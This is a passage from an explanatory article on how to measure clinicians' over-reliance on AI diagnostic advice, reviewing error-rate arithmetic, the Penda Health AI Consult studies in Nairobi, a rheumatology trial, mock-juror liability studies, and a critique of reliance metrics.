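| Clinicians use the AI only once | Either way, since they have had no time to learn its strengths or to stop checking it | Reliance is different in a second session some weeks later |
| Clinicians have no other resources | They follow the AI because they can't check its advice | Acceptance falls when they can look things up |
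| Mistakes have no consequences | They disagree with the AI more freely than they would at work | Acceptance rises when they expect someone to review their disagreements |

### The same over-reliance with different error rates

Trials with planted errors often make half of the advice wrong, but few hospitals would buy a system that bad. Suppose clinicians make 1,000 decisions and are right at first in 70% of them. They give up 20% of their right answers when the advice is wrong, and correct 40% of their mistakes when it is right. If the AI's errors are independent of theirs, the results are as follows:

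| | 50% of advice wrong | 5% of advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers that meet wrong advice | 350 | 35 |
| Misled decisions (20% of these) | 70 | 7 |
| Wrong first answers that meet right advice | 150 | 285 |
| Corrected decisions (40% of these) | 60 | 114 |
| Net change in right answers | −10 | +107 |

The over-reliance rate is 20% in both columns, but clinicians follow wrong advice ten times as often with one AI as with the other. To work out how many patients are at risk, a reader has to combine the over-reliance rate with the system's error rate in the clinic.

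Clinicians who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for them, so the 20% could rise in practice. Even if they gave up all 35 right answers, the more accurate AI would produce a net gain of 79. The harm would still matter on a large scale, because 7 misled decisions per 1,000 would add up to 2,800 a year in a clinic network with 400,000 annual visits.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) gives an error rate from real practice to compare with simulations. The study examined AI Consult, an assistant built on GPT-4o, at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. In the 2024 version studied, clinicians clicked a button when they wanted advice. Doctors reviewed 1,469 consultations in which clinicians had done so and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). In 67 of those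 115 (58%), the clinician's final notes at least partly reflected the harmful recommendation. Clinicians adopted beneficial advice only 22% of the time, and the paper suggests that they were much more likely to act on harmful guidance.

That comparison may be unfair to the clinicians. They had to change their plan to adopt beneficial advice, but harmful advice could match what they had already planned. Agweyu and colleagues audited the cases with major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. In such a case, the clinician was wrong before the advice and stayed wrong (pattern 000), so the AI missed a chance to help but did not mislead anyone. The 7.8% is therefore a useful estimate of how often this system gave bad advice, but the 58% is not an over-reliance rate.

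### Case mix

Adjusting for case mix requires knowing how often the AI is wrong on hard and easy cases, as well as how many of each a clinic sees. Suppose clinicians give up 30% of their right answers after wrong advice on hard cases and 10% on easy ones. A study with equal numbers of both would report 20%. In a clinic where a tenth of patients are hard to diagnose, the rate would be 12% if the AI were wrong equally often on hard and easy cases, but close to 30% if it made almost all its mistakes on the hard ones. Researchers should therefore report over-reliance separately for hard and easy cases, and hospitals should find out which of their patients the AI misdiagnoses.

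### Other resources and time

A 2026 trial shows how much access to other resources can affect the result. It tested Prof. Valmed, a language model with European certification for medical use, with 82 doctors in Germany and Norway. Like most studies described so far, it was a simulation. Each doctor diagnosed three written rheumatology cases, either with the system or in their usual way. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), doctors with the system took an average of 94 seconds to reach a diagnosis, compared with 206 seconds for the others. The leading diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases with the system and 35.0% without it.

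Doctors in the AI group were right only 22% of the time before they used the system and 33% of the time afterward. Doctors who used their usual resources did just as well. Without that comparison group, the rise would have looked like a benefit of the AI. The AI group's average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, so they in effect expected their accuracy to rise by 18 percentage points, but it rose by 11.

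The time saved depends on what doctors would otherwise do. Doctors in the comparison group probably spent much of their 206 seconds looking things up. In a busy clinic, a doctor who would not have looked anything up would not save that time, and reading the AI's answer would make the visit longer.

The researchers also report substantial over-reliance in exploratory analyses. However, the cases came from published reports of unusual diseases, the system's leading diagnosis was wrong in two-thirds of them, and only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatology specialists. The finding is a good reason to be careful with the system when a rare disease is possible, but a hospital cannot use it to estimate how often the system would mislead doctors in everyday practice.

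### Legal consequences

A doctor in a simulation can reject the AI's advice without worrying about a lawsuit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a June 2025 study in which mock jurors judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer (the study's date is from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). Jurors sided with the patient more often if the AI had flagged the problem (72.9% in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case) than if the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer sided with the patient when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

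In practice, radiologists have a reason to accept the AI's warnings even when they doubt them. If a radiologist dismisses a warning and turns out to be wrong, there is a record that the AI was right. Ordering another scan is safer for the radiologist, although the patient may not need it. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, calls this defensive medicine. The pressure is weaker when the AI finds nothing, because a radiologist who reports an abnormality anyway is unlikely to be sued for missing it. Simulations may therefore underestimate how often clinicians accept false alarms and overestimate how often they dismiss correct warnings.

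The order of steps may also affect how jurors judge a radiologist's error. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up study in which jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Some jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Others read that the radiologist had looked at it first without the AI and then again with it. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of the first group faulted the radiologist, compared with 53% of the second. A hospital might therefore prefer to use the AI as a second opinion for legal reasons, even though some experiments found that clinicians were more accurate when they saw the AI's advice first.

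These studies measured what jurors think, so they don't show whether fear of blame changes how much radiologists rely on AI. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of their participants that a panel will review every case in which they overrule the AI. If fear of blame matters, that half should accept more of the AI's warnings, whether right or wrong, so their sensitivity would rise and their specificity would fall.

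### Results from clinics in Nairobi

Penda replaced the button with a version of AI Consult that checked the clinician's notes automatically and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could then ignore it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on its introduction at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. It also ran the tool for the other half without showing them the results, as the Madrid study did with its hidden suggestions. The group totals add up to 39,579 visits, although the total in the abstract is 39,849.

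Independent doctors read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

Some of this improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. By the end of the study, typical notes were about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other. Reviewers could rate a clinician who gave good advice but did not write it down lower than one whom the AI had reminded to record it. The reviewers also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappa 0.23 for diagnosis), though random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference, not create one.

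Patients' own reports did not clearly differ. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Fewer than 40% of patients answered this question, and the study was too small to detect a difference of that size.

The clinicians were much more positive. Everyone in the AI group who answered an anonymous survey said that AI Consult had improved the quality of their care, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. But only 36 of the 57 clinicians (63%) responded. If none of the other 21 had seen an improvement, the share who did would drop from 100% to 63%. The survey results are in the same direction as the reviewers' findings, but they cannot confirm the size of the effect. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and helped to analyse and report it.

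The study also shows how much reliance can change after the first few weeks. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so seeing the alerts made little difference. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. Unresolved alerts fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. The estimated reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards. A one-hour simulation would have resembled the first month more than the later ones. But Penda changed so much at once that we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from practice with the tool.

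*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Penda whose main measure was a patient outcome, treatment failure. The researchers randomised 103 clinicians and analysed data from 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured AI Consult, but the difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The likely effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Reviewers again rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly.

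The two studies support the claim that AI Consult improved what clinicians wrote down, and probably some of their decisions. They have not shown that patients recovered better, but they do not rule out a modest benefit. The median visit was longer with the tool in the first study (16.4 minutes versus 13.0) but lasted 11 minutes in both groups in the second.

### Whether reliance is the right thing to measure

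Some researchers think that studies like those in the earlier sections measure the wrong things. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that the field concentrates too much on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, which they abbreviate to "TRAP". They say these measures miss much of what clinicians gain from AI, for four reasons:

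- Clinicians often follow part of a recommendation, but many studies make them accept or reject all of it.
- The AI may have a different role in the clinic, such as an alert or a triage tool, from the one it had in the study.
- The AI's task may be only part of the clinician's. A wrong diagnosis could still prompt a test that helps the patient.
- Clinicians may find uses that nobody planned, such as showing the AI's explanation to a patient or a colleague.

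Evidence from Nairobi supports several of these points. Of 1,000 red alerts in Agweyu and colleagues' randomised trial, clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. A study that allowed only "accept" or "reject" could have reported an acceptance rate of 20% or 77%, depending on how it counted partial agreement. Clinicians used the earlier version of the tool in only 47% of consultations, which a simulation that shows advice with every case could not have predicted. They may also have learned from the later version. The share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and did not fall in the other group. If the AI teaches a clinician to avoid a mistake, measures such as RAIR would not count that benefit because there is no longer a wrong answer to correct.

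The main reply to Sivaraman and colleagues is that harm from wrong advice can go unnoticed unless studies measure reliance. The safety review at Penda found 67 consultations in which the final notes reflected a harmful recommendation, yet follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Reviewers found these cases by comparing the advice with what the clinician did. Reviewers looking only at patient outcomes would have missed all 67, and a survey of satisfied clinicians would probably have missed them too, because clinicians who follow bad advice usually believe it is good. A wrong diagnosis may also lead to a useful test, which is a reason to record the tests as well as the mistake.

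Sivaraman and colleagues do not want to abandon these measures entirely, but they recommend more realistic studies that follow clinicians through to their actual goal. For example, radiologists could write a normal report instead of accepting or rejecting a label. Such studies can still measure reliance if researchers save the clinician's first opinion and the AI's advice. Their critique applies most strongly to studies that report a single acceptance rate and treat it as a measure of clinical value.

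### What ages when a new model replaces the old one

All three studies at Penda used GPT-4o, which stronger models have since replaced. Agweyu and colleagues call their trial results a "temporal benchmark", not a fixed estimate of what AI can do. The size of the benefit goes out of date first, because a better model gives clinicians more correct advice to accept. The harm can also change, since a new model's mistakes may be different and more convincing.

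How often clinicians should defer to the AI also changes when the model does. Suppose clinicians are right in 70% of yes-or-no cases and the AI in 80%, with independent errors. In 100 cases, they disagree 38 times, and the AI is right in 24 of those (63%). If a new model is right in 95% of cases, they disagree 32 times, and the AI is right in about 89% of those. A clinician who rejects the AI's answer in a third of disagreements might be using good judgement with the old model, but would reject a lot of correct advice from the new one. Training that taught clinicians to be sceptical of the old model could therefore do harm once the new one replaces it.

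The measures themselves do not become outdated, because RAIR and RSR mean the same thing whichever model gives the advice. But a better model makes RSR harder to estimate. In the earlier example of a study with 30 cases, an AI with 80% accuracy gave each clinician an average of 4.2 chances to be misled. An AI with 95% accuracy would give about one. To get the same number of chances, researchers would need four times as many cases or would have to plant errors in the advice.

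A hospital that has kept its cases and the clinicians' unaided answers can do part of the update without retesting the clinicians. It can run the new model on the same cases and count how many of the clinicians' mistakes the model could correct and how many of their right answers it would now contradict. The hospital will have to test the clinicians again to find out how they respond to the new advice.
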